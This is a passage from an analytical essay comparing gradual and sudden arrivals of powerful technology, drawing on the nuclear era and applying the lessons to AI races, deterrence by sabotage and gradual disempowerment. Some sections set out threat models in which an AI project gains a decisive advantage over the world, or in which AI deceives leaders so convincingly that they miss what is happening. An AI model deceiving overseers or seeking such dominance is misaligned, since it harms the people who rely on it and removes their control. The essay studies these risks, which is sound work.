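Small concessions can be hard to accept if they lead to larger ones. In 1939 Finland refused to give up some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and the refusal led to a costly war. Fearon suggests that the Finns feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more. But Fearon also found that this kind of war is possible only if the smallest feasible transfer of territory greatly changes the military odds. If states could trade land in small enough pieces, they could keep adjusting the bargain as the odds changed. This is a good argument for gradual shifts and a reason to worry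 about technologies like the atomic bomb, which could not come in small pieces.

Fearon also mentions that a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength, because this can avert an attack. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A state that has just invented a technology could likewise avert an attack by sharing it, provided that what it shares strengthens its rivals.

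### Surprise attacks and hidden programmes

Some technologies also reward whoever attacks first. Suppose that A wins with probability *p_f* if it attacks first and *p_s* if it is attacked. In Fearon's one-period version of the model, where war costs the two sides *c*_A and *c*_B, no peaceful division can hold if

*p_f* − *p_s* > *c*_A + *c*_B

If state A would win 70 percent of the time by attacking and 40 percent by defending, and each side would lose 0.1 of the value of what they dispute by fighting, the advantage of attacking first (0.3) exceeds their combined losses (0.2). At least one side then gains by attacking, whatever deal they make. Fearon doubts that this alone has often caused a war. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. A sudden new weapon is more worrying in this respect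 because no state has experience of living at peace with it.

Fearon and Powell mostly treat a shift of power as something that happens by itself, like economic growth. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If rivals can observe the investment perfectly, their threat to attack before it pays off deters the state from making it. If the state can hide the investment, it may try to finish before anyone finds out. Rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is making the investment.

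A state can have reason to strike first even when it thinks a rival is unlikely to get a new weapon. If facing the finished weapon would harm the state ten times as much as a preventive strike would, striking is less harmful on average than waiting once the state thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that the weapon is on the way. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, which they accused of hiding weapons of mass destruction, and found no active programme to build them.

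Openness therefore helps keep the peace, though in this model it does so by making the threat of attack effective. Better information about intentions can also make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain grew more willing to fight in 1939 as it became more certain that no concession it could accept would satisfy Hitler.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

After Hiroshima the United States was the strongest country in the world, but in these models' terms it was also the declining side, because its atomic monopoly would end as soon as another country built a bomb. The Soviet Union did so after four years, at the lower end of the Franck committee's guess about the American head start.

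The American stockpile grew slowly at first. The mid-year figures below for 1946 to 1948 come from the historian David Alan Rosenberg. The 1949 figure comes from data that the US government later declassified.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Stalin starts a crash programme in August |
| 1946 | 9 | First experimental reactor runs in December |
| 1947 | 13 | Construction of plutonium plants |
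| 1948 | 50 | First plutonium production reactor starts in June |
| 1949 | 170 | First test on 29 August |

America could have done even less at short notice than these numbers suggest. Rosenberg found that none of the bombs in the stockpile up to 1948 was assembled, and that 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

Several prominent people argued for using America's nuclear monopoly before it ended. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But much of what Russell said at the time was more conditional. He wanted America to threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. Groves wrote in 1946 that a realistic America would destroy any unfriendly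 country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. In 1948 Churchill, then out of office, urged the West to settle its differences with Moscow while it alone had the bomb.

The calls became more open after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the US navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that America should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week. Truman then said on the radio that Americans did not believe in preventive war. The timing fits Fearon's argument, since the pressure to act should be greatest when the advantage is about to disappear.

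None of this led to an attack, partly because America might not have won quickly. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe, where few American soldiers remained.

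American officials also thought they had more time than they did. In 1948 the CIA considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 the most likely. A government that expects its advantage to fade over five years has less reason to attack than one that expects to lose it next month. And many American leaders found starting a war morally repugnant, a motive the models leave out.

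The outcome is consistent with Fearon's condition, because the war would have been expensive and the expected shift was fairly slow. But it is weak evidence for the condition, because nobody measured America's chances of victory or how its leaders weighed the future, and other plausible values for these would have predicted a war. The United States also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and his co-authors note, but again did not.

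### How Hiroshima changed the Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had run a small atomic programme since 1943, and Soviet spies kept it well informed. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, passed on a description of the plutonium bomb. Yet Stalin did not give the programme top priority until 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. He then put it under a special committee led by Lavrenty Beria, the head of his secret police, and let it draw on almost any resources it needed. According to the historian David Holloway, Stalin told the programme's leaders that Hiroshima had shaken the whole world and that "the equilibrium has been destroyed".

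Earlier disclosure probably would not have prevented this, because Stalin already knew about the American programme from his spies and was moved to act by seeing the bomb destroy a city. He could still have learned from a formal statement that America was willing to negotiate, which his spies could not tell him. The demonstration the Chicago scientists wanted might have impressed him less than a destroyed city did, but it would still have shown that the weapon worked.

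Slower stockpiling looks even less promising. America added only four bombs between mid-1946 and mid-1947, yet the Soviet programme continued at full speed. A handful of atomic bombs was already enough to make Stalin want his own. The Soviet timetable depended mainly on how fast the country could find uranium and build reactors. Holloway estimates that espionage saved it one or two years, so without it the first Soviet test would probably have come in 1950 or 1951.

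An agreement on control was probably the best opportunity to avoid the race, but it faced the same commitment problem. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations atomic energy commission, proposed an international authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. America would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. Each government asked the other to give up its advantage before being sure of getting anything in return. Smaller reciprocal steps might have helped, but America had only nine bombs and the Soviet Union had none, which left little to divide into steps.

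### Can a gradual AI race still produce one winner?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. Using it would itself be a decisive event. Many people expect such a lead only if AI improves very suddenly, because they think competitors would stay close behind in a gradual race.

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, argued that a gradual race could also give one AI project enough of a lead to take over the world. He assumed for the sake of argument that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world at any point since that revolution began. At the faster speed, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology,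 and a company can guard its ideas more easily than a whole economy can. He put the chance that a single AI project would gain such an advantage at 30 percent or more, even if progress was gradual.

Kokotajlo later acknowledged in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 300 ideas that its rivals lack. If the rivals gain 100 ideas a year, they need three years to catch up. If progress speeds up and they gain 1,000 a year, they need less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to increase its private stock to 3,000 ideas. That is hard if most of its progress comes from public discoveries that also help its rivals.

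Kokotajlo wrote that the correction led him to nearly the opposite of the original argument's conclusion for a widely distributed race, because leads shrink automatically as general progress speeds up. He still thought that one corporation with about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start could probably reach a decisive advantage. The argument therefore depends on how concentrated the research is and whether the leader keeps its best ideas to itself.

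Hendrycks and his co-authors describe how a lead could widen quickly. A developer with an AI that did world-class research at 100 times human speed could run 10,000 copies of it at once. Even if the copies sped up AI development only tenfold overall, the developer would make a decade of progress in a year. Rivals would then face a large shift of power within one or two of their planning periods, which is the situation in which Fearon expects war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies his argument to AI that far exceeds human abilities and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state has built it.

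### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using this threat to keep the peace. Its central idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which nuclear powers avoid attacking because the other side would retaliate. Under MAIM, any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade the training of its models, launch cyberattacks on its computers or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already in this position.

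They use the same reasoning against proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. The United States could hide the original project in the desert, but satellites would easily find a huge computing complex today. China would not wait for the new project to succeed, because success could leave China at America's mercy and failure could release an AI that nobody controls. The project would therefore provoke an attack, although its supporters hope it would make one impossible.

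Debs and Monteiro's result gives the proposal some support, because a visible threat of preventive attack can stop a state from seeking a sudden advantage. But rivals have to be able to see what they are threatening to attack. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes on AI policy, argued in 2025 that AI lacks the clear signals that make nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas progress towards superintelligence might consist of better algorithms on computers that a company already uses for ordinary business, with no particular day on which rivals had to act.

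Gradual progress makes this difficulty worse. If each new model adds only a little to one country's lead, no single model justifies bombing a data centre, and the rival may keep waiting until the leader is too strong to stop. A rival that fears this outcome might choose a low threshold and strike early. In Fearon's model, small steps keep the peace because the rising state makes concessions along the way, and without those concessions they may only postpone the crisis.

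A threat of sabotage is more believable when the state making it would lose little by carrying it out. But those low losses also make an attack easier to trigger, because in Powell's model a smaller shift of power is enough to start a war that destroys less. If an attack destroyed only 1 percent of the value at stake, a patient state would fight over a shift of about one percentage point. The comparison is loose, since sabotage delays a project, while war in the model settles the contest. A state might therefore have to repeat the sabotage every year or so, risking escalation each time.

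Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipate some of these problems. They recommend that governments tell one another which actions would bring which response, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them. These measures would make deterrence safer, but they require some of the cooperation that is missing when governments have to rely on threats. Kokotajlo has moved in a similar direction with *AI 2040*, a plan he wrote with several co-authors. According to Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, the plan has the United States and China become extremely open with each other about AI research so that neither needs to race.

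### Could an AI lead undo nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that an AI lead would let one state dominate the others. Deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. As long as a country can retaliate, any state that defeated it would lose several cities. In Powell's terms, *d* is then so large that even a big shift of power should not cause a war.

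*Superintelligence Strategy* lists ways in which AI might remove that protection. Better sensors and analysis could reveal missile submarines. AI might locate every mobile launcher on land, or guide a missile defence good enough to stop the few weapons that survived a first strike. It could also deceive leaders so convincingly that they would not know what was happening. Any of these would be especially dangerous because it would shift power and reduce the harm an attacker could expect from war at the same time.

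Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, thought deterrence would probably survive. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of its opponent's weapons at almost the same moment, without a realistic rehearsal, while the opponent could add decoys and move the weapons around. If a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. In the other 63 percent of cases, at least one launcher survives, possibly with several warheads.

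That calculation assumes each launcher survives or fails independently. A breakthrough in tracking submarines might reveal all of them at once, so the chance of destroying every launcher could be much higher. An attacker would still need great confidence in a system it had never used in war. Like the physicists of 1942, its leaders would be relying on a calculation they could not test, but they would also face an enemy trying to make it wrong.

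The greater danger may come from the side that fears losing its deterrent. A government that expects a rival to be able to find all its submarines in three years has a reason to act before then, even if it is wrong. It might order its forces to launch on the first warning of an attack, which would make accidental war more likely, or try to destroy the rival's AI programme. Slower progress would give it time for safer responses, such as building more launchers and better decoys. A new missile submarine, for example, takes most of a decade to build.

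## Whether gradual change weakens alarm and restraint

When power shifts slowly, rivals have time to bargain, and when a technology spreads slowly, everyone else has time to prepare. But people may waste that time if nothing frightens them. Some defenders of the atomic bombings have argued that Hiroshima did more to prevent nuclear war than any gradual introduction of the bomb could have, because afterwards everyone knew what the weapon did to a city. If they are right, a technology that arrives in small steps might never alarm people enough to make them hold back.

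### The wartime argument for a shock

James B. Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, helped run the atomic programme and sat on the Interim Committee. In September 1944 he and Vannevar Bush, who directed America's wartime research, urged Stimson to demonstrate the first bomb to the Japanese before using it on them, according to the newspaper report *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*. But by the following summer Conant wanted to use it in combat. His granddaughter, Jennet Conant, writes in *From Triumph to Terror* that his main argument was the need to prove the bomb's "devastating strength", so that governments would see that war had become too destructive.

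Compton made a similar case in the letter he sent to Stimson with the Franck Report. He wrote that without a "military demonstration" it might be impossible to convince the world that lasting security required national sacrifices. Wellerstein points out on his blog Restricted Data that Compton regarded the destruction of a city as itself a demonstration.

Stimson's wartime reasoning was mostly about Japan, which he thought "must be administered a tremendous shock", as Time's *Least Abhorrent Choice* quotes him. He endorsed the wider argument later, in a February 1947 letter to the broadcaster Raymond Swing. He reported Conant's view that only actual use could awaken the world to the need to abolish war, and agreed with it. By then Stimson was defending the bombings against public criticism, so the letter is weak evidence of his motives in 1945.

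Franck's committee feared that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control, while Conant expected horror to make governments agree despite their distrust. But Conant also thought too much fear could backfire. According to American Heritage's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?* (2026), he compared the public to a diabetic whose doctor has to frighten him into keeping to his diet, but who may give up and overeat if frightened too much.

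### A line that holds because it is sharp

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why a sharp distinction might restrain people better than a gradual scale. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he considered how two enemies who can hardly talk to each other can keep a war limited. They need a limit that each can recognise without negotiation and expect the other to recognise too. "No nuclear weapons" is such a limit, but "no nuclear weapons above one kiloton" is not, because nothing makes one kiloton a more natural limit than two, and soldiers under attack cannot measure a blast precisely. A side hit by a two-kiloton explosion would not know whether its enemy had miscalculated or abandoned the limit.

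Schelling accepted that a small nuclear weapon might do no more damage than a large load of ordinary explosives, but he thought it was different because people treated it as different and expected one another to do so. On this account, even one small, militarily sensible use would do great harm, because it would leave both sides looking for a new limit on a continuous scale. Michael Krepon, an arms control expert, drew a similar lesson from Nagasaki in Arms Control Wonk's *The Least Abhorrent Choice* (2010), writing that once a state has crossed the nuclear threshold, stopping further use will take "superhuman effort".

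American officials recognized the line between nuclear and conventional weapons and wanted to get rid of it. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, said that the government somehow had to remove the taboo on using nuclear weapons. A policy approved that October treated them as just as available for use as other munitions. Two years later President Eisenhower told reporters he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". By 1964 President Johnson was taking the opposite position in public, insisting that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon.

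The political scientist Nina Tannenwald traced this change in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) by comparing four wars in which America could have used the bomb. In 1945 its leaders hardly asked whether they should. During the Korean War they discussed using it repeatedly, but worried about the public reaction. By the time of the Vietnam War, several senior officials thought using it would be wrong, and in the 1991 Gulf War the government barely considered it. Tannenwald credits much of the change to protest movements, governments without nuclear weapons and debates at the United Nations. The fallout from Castle Bravo in 1954 gave the protesters and these governments a powerful grievance.

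Non-use alone does not prove that there was a taboo. Wellerstein explains on Restricted Data that small nuclear weapons offered little advantage in Vietnam. They were best suited to attacking massed troops and columns of tanks, but the Viet Cong and the North Vietnamese army usually moved in small groups under trees. An American commander who had located an enemy base could bomb it with ordinary explosives. This explanation fits Korea less well, because Chinese troops there sometimes attacked in large numbers. Krepon writes that Truman quickly dismissed any adviser who proposed using atomic bombs in Korea. But in November 1950 Truman also told reporters that their use was under active consideration, which worried the British prime minister so much that he went to Washington.

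### If the first nuclear weapons had been very small

Physics prevented the designers of 1945 from starting with a weak bomb. Suppose they could have, and the first nuclear weapon had resembled the Davy Crockett, which the American army deployed in 1961. A small crew fired it from a tripod or a jeep, and it had a range of up to about four kilometres. Its yield was 10 to 20 tons of TNT, roughly one and a half to three times that of the heaviest conventional bomb of the Second World War.

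Generals would probably have treated such a weapon as unusually good artillery. If its designers had then doubled the yield every year, they would have gone from 15 tons to Hiroshima's 15 kilotons in ten years, and to the 15 megatons of Castle Bravo in another ten. No single doubling would have been the obvious place to stop. An army that had already fired a hundred-ton weapon could easily have argued for a two-hundred-ton one. Schelling's line depends on a gap between nuclear and conventional weapons, and this gradual increase would have closed it.

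The real Davy Crockett is only partial evidence about this imaginary history. No army ever fired one in combat, and America withdrew the weapon in 1971. This suggests that very small weapons do not easily weaken an established line, but it is little evidence about whether a line would have formed if such weapons had come first. One might have formed anyway because of radiation. At yields this low, radiation could kill people too far away for the blast to kill them, so soldiers might have come to think of the weapon as a kind of poison.

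Escalating by target could have had the opposite effect from escalating by yield. Wellerstein argues in the post about Compton's letter that demonstrating the bomb first would have marked it as something other than an ordinary weapon, so the American government would plainly have crossed a line by then destroying a city. He thinks this is one reason the idea had little chance, since officials had not yet decided whether the bomb was special and secrecy let them put off the question. Starting with an explosion over Tokyo Bay might therefore have established that line earlier than Hiroshima did.

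Wellerstein nevertheless has some sympathy for scientists who thought it better to use small, crude bombs in war before much larger ones arrived. Without Hiroshima and Nagasaki, people would have had no example of what nuclear weapons do. Frank von Hippel and Fumihiko Yoshida, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked whether a decision not to use the bomb would have created as strong a taboo as the horror of the two bombings did. They answered "Perhaps not", and added that nobody will ever know.

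### What the shock of 1945 did

Horror at Hiroshima does not seem to have created the nuclear taboo directly, because American public opinion showed little sign of it soon afterwards. On 26 August 1945, 85 percent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of the bombings, and American Heritage reports that only 1.7 percent of 595 newspaper editorials that year opposed them. In a Roper poll that autumn, about 23 percent of Americans said their country should have dropped many more bombs before Japan had a chance to surrender. Only 14 percent thought it should have demonstrated the bomb first.

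Half of the Americans whom Gallup asked in August opposed using poison gas on the Japanese, even if it would have saved American lives. So the stronger taboo at the time was against a weapon that had arrived in steps. French troops used tear gas in 1914. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and both sides then moved on to phosgene and mustard gas. An 1899 declaration had banned projectiles designed to spread poisonous gas, but the Germans claimed to respect it because they released their chlorine from cylinders. Each step helped to excuse the next while the war lasted, much as the shock thesis predicts. But in 1925 governments agreed to ban the use of gas in war, and the armies that fought in Europe in the Second World War did not use it on the battlefield, in large part because they feared retaliation.

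The case of gas is therefore evidence that a taboo can form after a gradual introduction, but the delay can be deadly, since gas killed about 90,000 soldiers before the ban. The comparison with the bomb is uneven, because people had 27 years to settle their opinions about gas and less than three weeks to do so about the bomb.

*American Heritage* says approval of the atomic bombings halved within two years, but does not name the poll. In 2005, 57 percent of Americans told Gallup that they approved, so if the early fall was that large, it did not last. Although the bombings were sudden, the public learned about much of the horror gradually after 1945. John Hersey's account of six survivors filled an issue of *The New Yorker* in August 1946, and knowledge of radiation sickness spread over months and years.

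The shock did quickly make governments consider ideas they would normally have dismissed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946, on which Baruch based his proposal for an international atomic authority. No other weapon of the 1940s was the subject of such a plan. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a spectacular technology can widen the range of feasible policies, but they also credit the recent war, the rebuilding of international institutions and the sudden fame of the atomic scientists.

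By mid-1947 even strong supporters of international control had given up. Oppenheimer, who had helped write the plan, asked the American delegate to withdraw from the negotiations. Fear of the bomb had not made Washington and Moscow trust each other, so it could not solve the commitment problem in Baruch's proposal. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (1953), Oppenheimer recalled the early impression that the bomb might mark "the end of such wars for mankind".

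Shock also pushed people towards building more bombs. In November 1945 Conant told a Senate subcommittee that international control was "the only line of defense" against the bomb, as The Harvard Crimson's *Conant Raps Atom Secrecy* (1945) reported. Yet weeks after the Japanese surrender he had written to the War Department that the country must expect atomic weapons in future wars and prepare for them. Jennet Conant adds that he asked Harvard's librarian about microfilming the essential records of civilisation and burying copies in ten places. He was as alarmed as he had wanted everyone else to be, and his alarm gave him reason to support both international control and preparation for atomic war.

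Hiroshima was not enough to create the taboo on nuclear weapons, and it may not have been necessary. It gave later campaigners photographs, survivors and an undeniable example, and it left a wide gap between nuclear and conventional weapons for them to defend. Establishing the taboo still took more than a decade of political work.

### How strong the taboo is now

Survey experiments suggest that the American public's attachment to the rule is fairly weak. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), the political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino had Americans read a fictional news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria. The president could destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles, either of which would kill about the same number of civilians. The researchers varied the strikes' chances of success. About 19 percent of participants preferred the nuclear strike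 when both had a 90 percent chance, and about 51 percent did when the conventional strike had only a 45 percent chance.

People who opposed the nuclear strike did so mainly because they feared setting a precedent that might lead others to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies. Schelling would have expected this answer, because people who give it are treating the line as a useful convention. It fits less well with a taboo in the strict sense, which people would keep without calculating the consequences.

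Sagan and Valentino went further in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), which recreated the choice America faced in 1945. In its scenario, Iran attacks an American warship, America invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can continue the invasion, in which about 20,000 more American soldiers would die, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing Mashhad, its second-largest city. The table shows how many participants preferred each version of the attack to continuing the invasion.

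| Attack on Mashhad | Expected civilian deaths | Preferred the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional bombing | 100,000 | 67% |
| One nuclear weapon | 100,000 | 56% |
| One nuclear weapon | 2 million | 48% |

Support differs by about 11 percentage points between the first two rows. Since the deaths are the same in both, that difference roughly measures aversion to nuclear weapons as such. Killing twenty times as many civilians reduced support by only another eight points.

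The people who gave these answers were imagining a war, and they would not be the ones ordering a nuclear strike. Presidents and their advisers may feel the taboo more strongly, as Tannenwald's history suggests, or worry more about retaliation. The experiments still weaken the claim that Hiroshima left Americans with a lasting moral revulsion. But opinion about the original bombings has changed since 1945. When Sagan and Valentino repeated the Roper question in 2015, about 32 percent thought the United States should have demonstrated the bomb first, up from 14 percent in 1945, and fewer than 3 percent thought it should have dropped more bombs.

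### Officials who saw another burned city

The best wartime evidence that earlier steps can dull alarm comes from the American officials who toured Hiroshima after the surrender. Many had already seen cities that firebombing had destroyed. Rhodes told Patel that Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not look very different from those cities to them, and that policymakers went home thinking the new bombs were less destructive than people had claimed. When the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, the general sense in Washington was that a nuclear war could be fought but would take quite a few bombs.

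The air force then made the bombs look weaker still by counting only the damage from blast. Nuclear weapons also start enormous fires, which usually destroy a larger area. If a 300-kiloton warhead exploded over the Pentagon, according to Rhodes, the blast would reach about as far as the Capitol, but the fire would burn everything out to the Beltway, the ring road around Washington. Planners who ignored fire could conclude that they needed 60 weapons for Moscow alone.

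Habituation alone does not explain the size of the arsenal. Rhodes also describes a contest for money, in which more targets justified more bombs and more bombs justified more aircraft. The air force therefore had good reason to prefer the method of calculation that made each bomb look weak. According to Rhodes, it had 47 percent of the defence budget by the mid-1950s, and the army and navy then looked for nuclear weapons of their own.

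Rhodes doubted that the officials' impression made nuclear war more likely, because a single aircraft had plainly done what had previously taken hundreds. Firebombing had made officials used to seeing cities burned, but not to seeing it done so easily.

### Getting used to slow change

In a 2019 study of how people respond to gradual change, Frances Moore and colleagues analysed more than two billion Twitter posts by people in the United States to see when they commented on the temperature. Users commented more when the temperature was unusual for the place and season, but they judged what was unusual by recent experience, mainly the weather of two to eight years earlier. When unusual temperatures kept returning, people stopped remarking on them after about five years.

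The adaptation model suggests that habituation is most harmful where society adapts slowly. Suppose people compare what a technology can do today with what it could do five years ago. A sudden jump of 100 points then looks like a change of 100 for five years, while a ten-year ramp to the same level never looks like a change of more than 50. If society adapts quickly, the ramp's adaptation gap peaks at only 20 points, so the muted reaction does little harm. If society adapts only as fast as workers leave disrupted jobs, the gap peaks at 88 points, but people still see a change of at most 50.

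Moore and her colleagues also measured the mood of the posts to check whether users had adapted. They found that extreme temperatures still worsened users' mood, even after people had stopped mentioning the weather. People who stop talking about a change may therefore have adapted to it, or they may only have stopped comparing the present with the past. A developer or government that takes a lack of complaints as a sign that society has adapted could easily be wrong.

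Presenting a gradual trend as a series of yes-or-no outcomes can restore some of the alarm. In a 2025 study, Grace Liu and colleagues showed people the climate record of a fictional town. Some saw a graph of its slowly rising winter temperatures, and others saw whether its lake had frozen each year. Both displays represented the same warming, but on a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the temperatures rated the effect of climate change at about 6.6 on average, while those who saw the lake record rated it at about 7.5. The result also held with records from real lakes. People who saw the yes-or-no version tended to perceive a sudden shift in the gradual trend.

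So the public can notice a gradual change, though it can be slow to do so. Anyone who reports on a technology can choose a clear threshold, such as whether it lets a beginner do what previously took an expert, and announce when the technology crosses it. Presentation has also mattered for AI itself, as when ChatGPT attracted far more attention than similar models that were already available. But a higher rating in a survey is a small response, and Liu's experiments did not test whether anyone would give something up to prevent the change.

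### Whether leaders use the time

Even people who notice a danger may do nothing about it. Gwern Branwen's essay *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* (2014) retells the early history of nuclear weapons, withholding the names until the end. A rich country develops the bomb and uses an early version abroad, killing hundreds of thousands of people. Experts expect the technology to grow stronger over two or three decades, and a hostile rival to need at least one decade to copy it. John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on the bomb, proposes an ultimatum under which the rival must accept inspections or be destroyed. Others propose treaties, a United Nations agency or sharing the technology. The leaders do nothing meaningful, and the rival succeeds in half the expected time.

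The parable challenges gradualism because the leaders had years of warning, knew exactly what the technology could do, and still reached no agreement. It challenges the shock thesis at least as much, because they had also seen two cities destroyed. If a shock followed by four years of warning was not enough, neither shock nor warning is reliable alone.

Gwern overstates the inaction, since the American government did propose international control and negotiated over it for more than a year. Several readers objected that von Neumann's plan was worse than doing nothing. One pointed out that America would have had to inspect every potential rival and punish every refusal for as long as nuclear weapons remained dangerous. Gwern answered that bomb-making has natural bottlenecks, such as uranium ore, and that surviving the Cold War doesn't prove the policy was wise, just as winning the lottery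 doesn't prove it was wise to buy a ticket. He is right about survival, but that isn't evidence that an ultimatum would have been safer.

The leaders may have been less interested in control because they expected to have plenty of time. After November 1945, Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find that such estimates made hard-headed officials more committed to the American arsenal, because they expected to stay ahead. A gradual path can give leaders more time but also lead them to overestimate how much they have.

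Leaders have sometimes acted on slow dangers. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs, gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in 1987 governments agreed on a treaty to limit CFCs. But the discovery of a large hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985 helped speed up the negotiations by giving politicians a visible reason to act. Scientists and manufacturers had already had time to prepare because of the early warning.

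### Trading a sudden catastrophe for a slow one

If releasing a technology in steps reduces alarm, it could add to the accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh describes. Suppose that every release weakens some institution by 2 percent and that regulators compare each release only with the one before. The regulators might reasonably approve every release, yet after 35 of them the institution would have lost about half its strength. Kasirzadeh therefore wants governments to watch how harms interact across society, and also to check the most powerful systems one at a time.

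Jedlička replied that people notice growing harm, organise and resist. The weather study suggests a limit to this defence, because people can keep suffering from a change after they stop talking about it. Slow damage often leaves time for repair, which is a better reason for hope. A country can rebuild a weakened court or newspaper as long as enough people still want it and have the power to insist on it.

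Jan Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would keep that power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI took over these roles, institutions would have less reason to care what people want. A state funded by taxes from AI companies might listen to its citizens no more than some oil-rich governments do. Companies and countries that kept humans in charge would risk falling behind those that did not. People could lose power this way without any AI seizing it, and the loss might not be visible on any particular day.

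Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied on the LessWrong forum that he was sceptical of this outcome if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its users intended, because people could then rely on AI advisers to warn them and represent their interests. This is a strong objection to the idea that humanity would gradually lose power without noticing. It is less convincing for people who own little, since a good adviser can tell workers that they have lost bargaining power but cannot restore it.

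Workers would lose this influence whether AI was released gradually or suddenly, because the same systems would replace the same workers. But a gradual release could make resistance harder to organise. If AI displaced 5 percent of workers each year, the newly displaced would always be a small minority, and after ten years half the workforce would have lost the power to strike. If it displaced half the workforce in one year, those workers would share a grievance, and many would still have savings and unions. However, they would have far less time to agree on demands, and whoever controlled the new systems would already be able to refuse them.

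## Competition, hidden progress and the pace of development

Early releases can set off a race that speeds up development, but withholding a product may only let progress build up for a later release. A company that releases weak systems slowly can still use much stronger ones internally.

### What a pause might store up

An overhang is unused capacity that lets capability jump once a limit or pause ends. In AI, the capacity is usually computing power. Training a model takes a lot of it, and chips can keep improving during a ban on training.

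Suppose developers train one new system a year on the best hardware available, and hardware doubles in power every year. Without a pause, each system uses twice the computing power of the one before. If governments ban new training for two years, the first system trained after the ban uses four times the computing power of the last one trained before it. Developers reach the same level on the same date, but everyone else faces one fourfold jump instead of two twofold ones. If researchers also spent the pause finding methods that doubled what they could get from each chip every year, the jump in effective computing power would be sixteenfold.

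In 2023 Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* used the idea of overhang to argue for reaching AGI soon. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines, meaning AGI arrives soon, and a slow takeoff, meaning AGI then leads gradually to much more powerful systems. He argued that an early arrival would leave "less of a compute overhang", so later progress would be slower and people would have more time to solve the safety problem and adapt. He also thought short timelines made coordination easier.

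*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a longer defence of the same position, adds that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. Suppose a month of safety research on systems close to AGI achieves as much as three months of research on today's weaker ones. Reaching AGI a year sooner is then worthwhile if it lengthens the takeoff by more than four months. If AGI arrives sooner but the takeoff is just as fast, researchers lose a year and gain nothing.

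One weakness in Altman's argument is that developers in 2023 were spending far less on each system than they could have if AGI had seemed close. An AGI built then would have arrived with a large overhang of money and of chips used for other work, so its makers could have scaled it up quickly. Altman's later plans also fit badly with his argument, according to *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In early 2024 newspapers reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production. More chips make a fast takeoff easier, even if developers use them as they arrive and so create no overhang.

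### Whether overhangs happen

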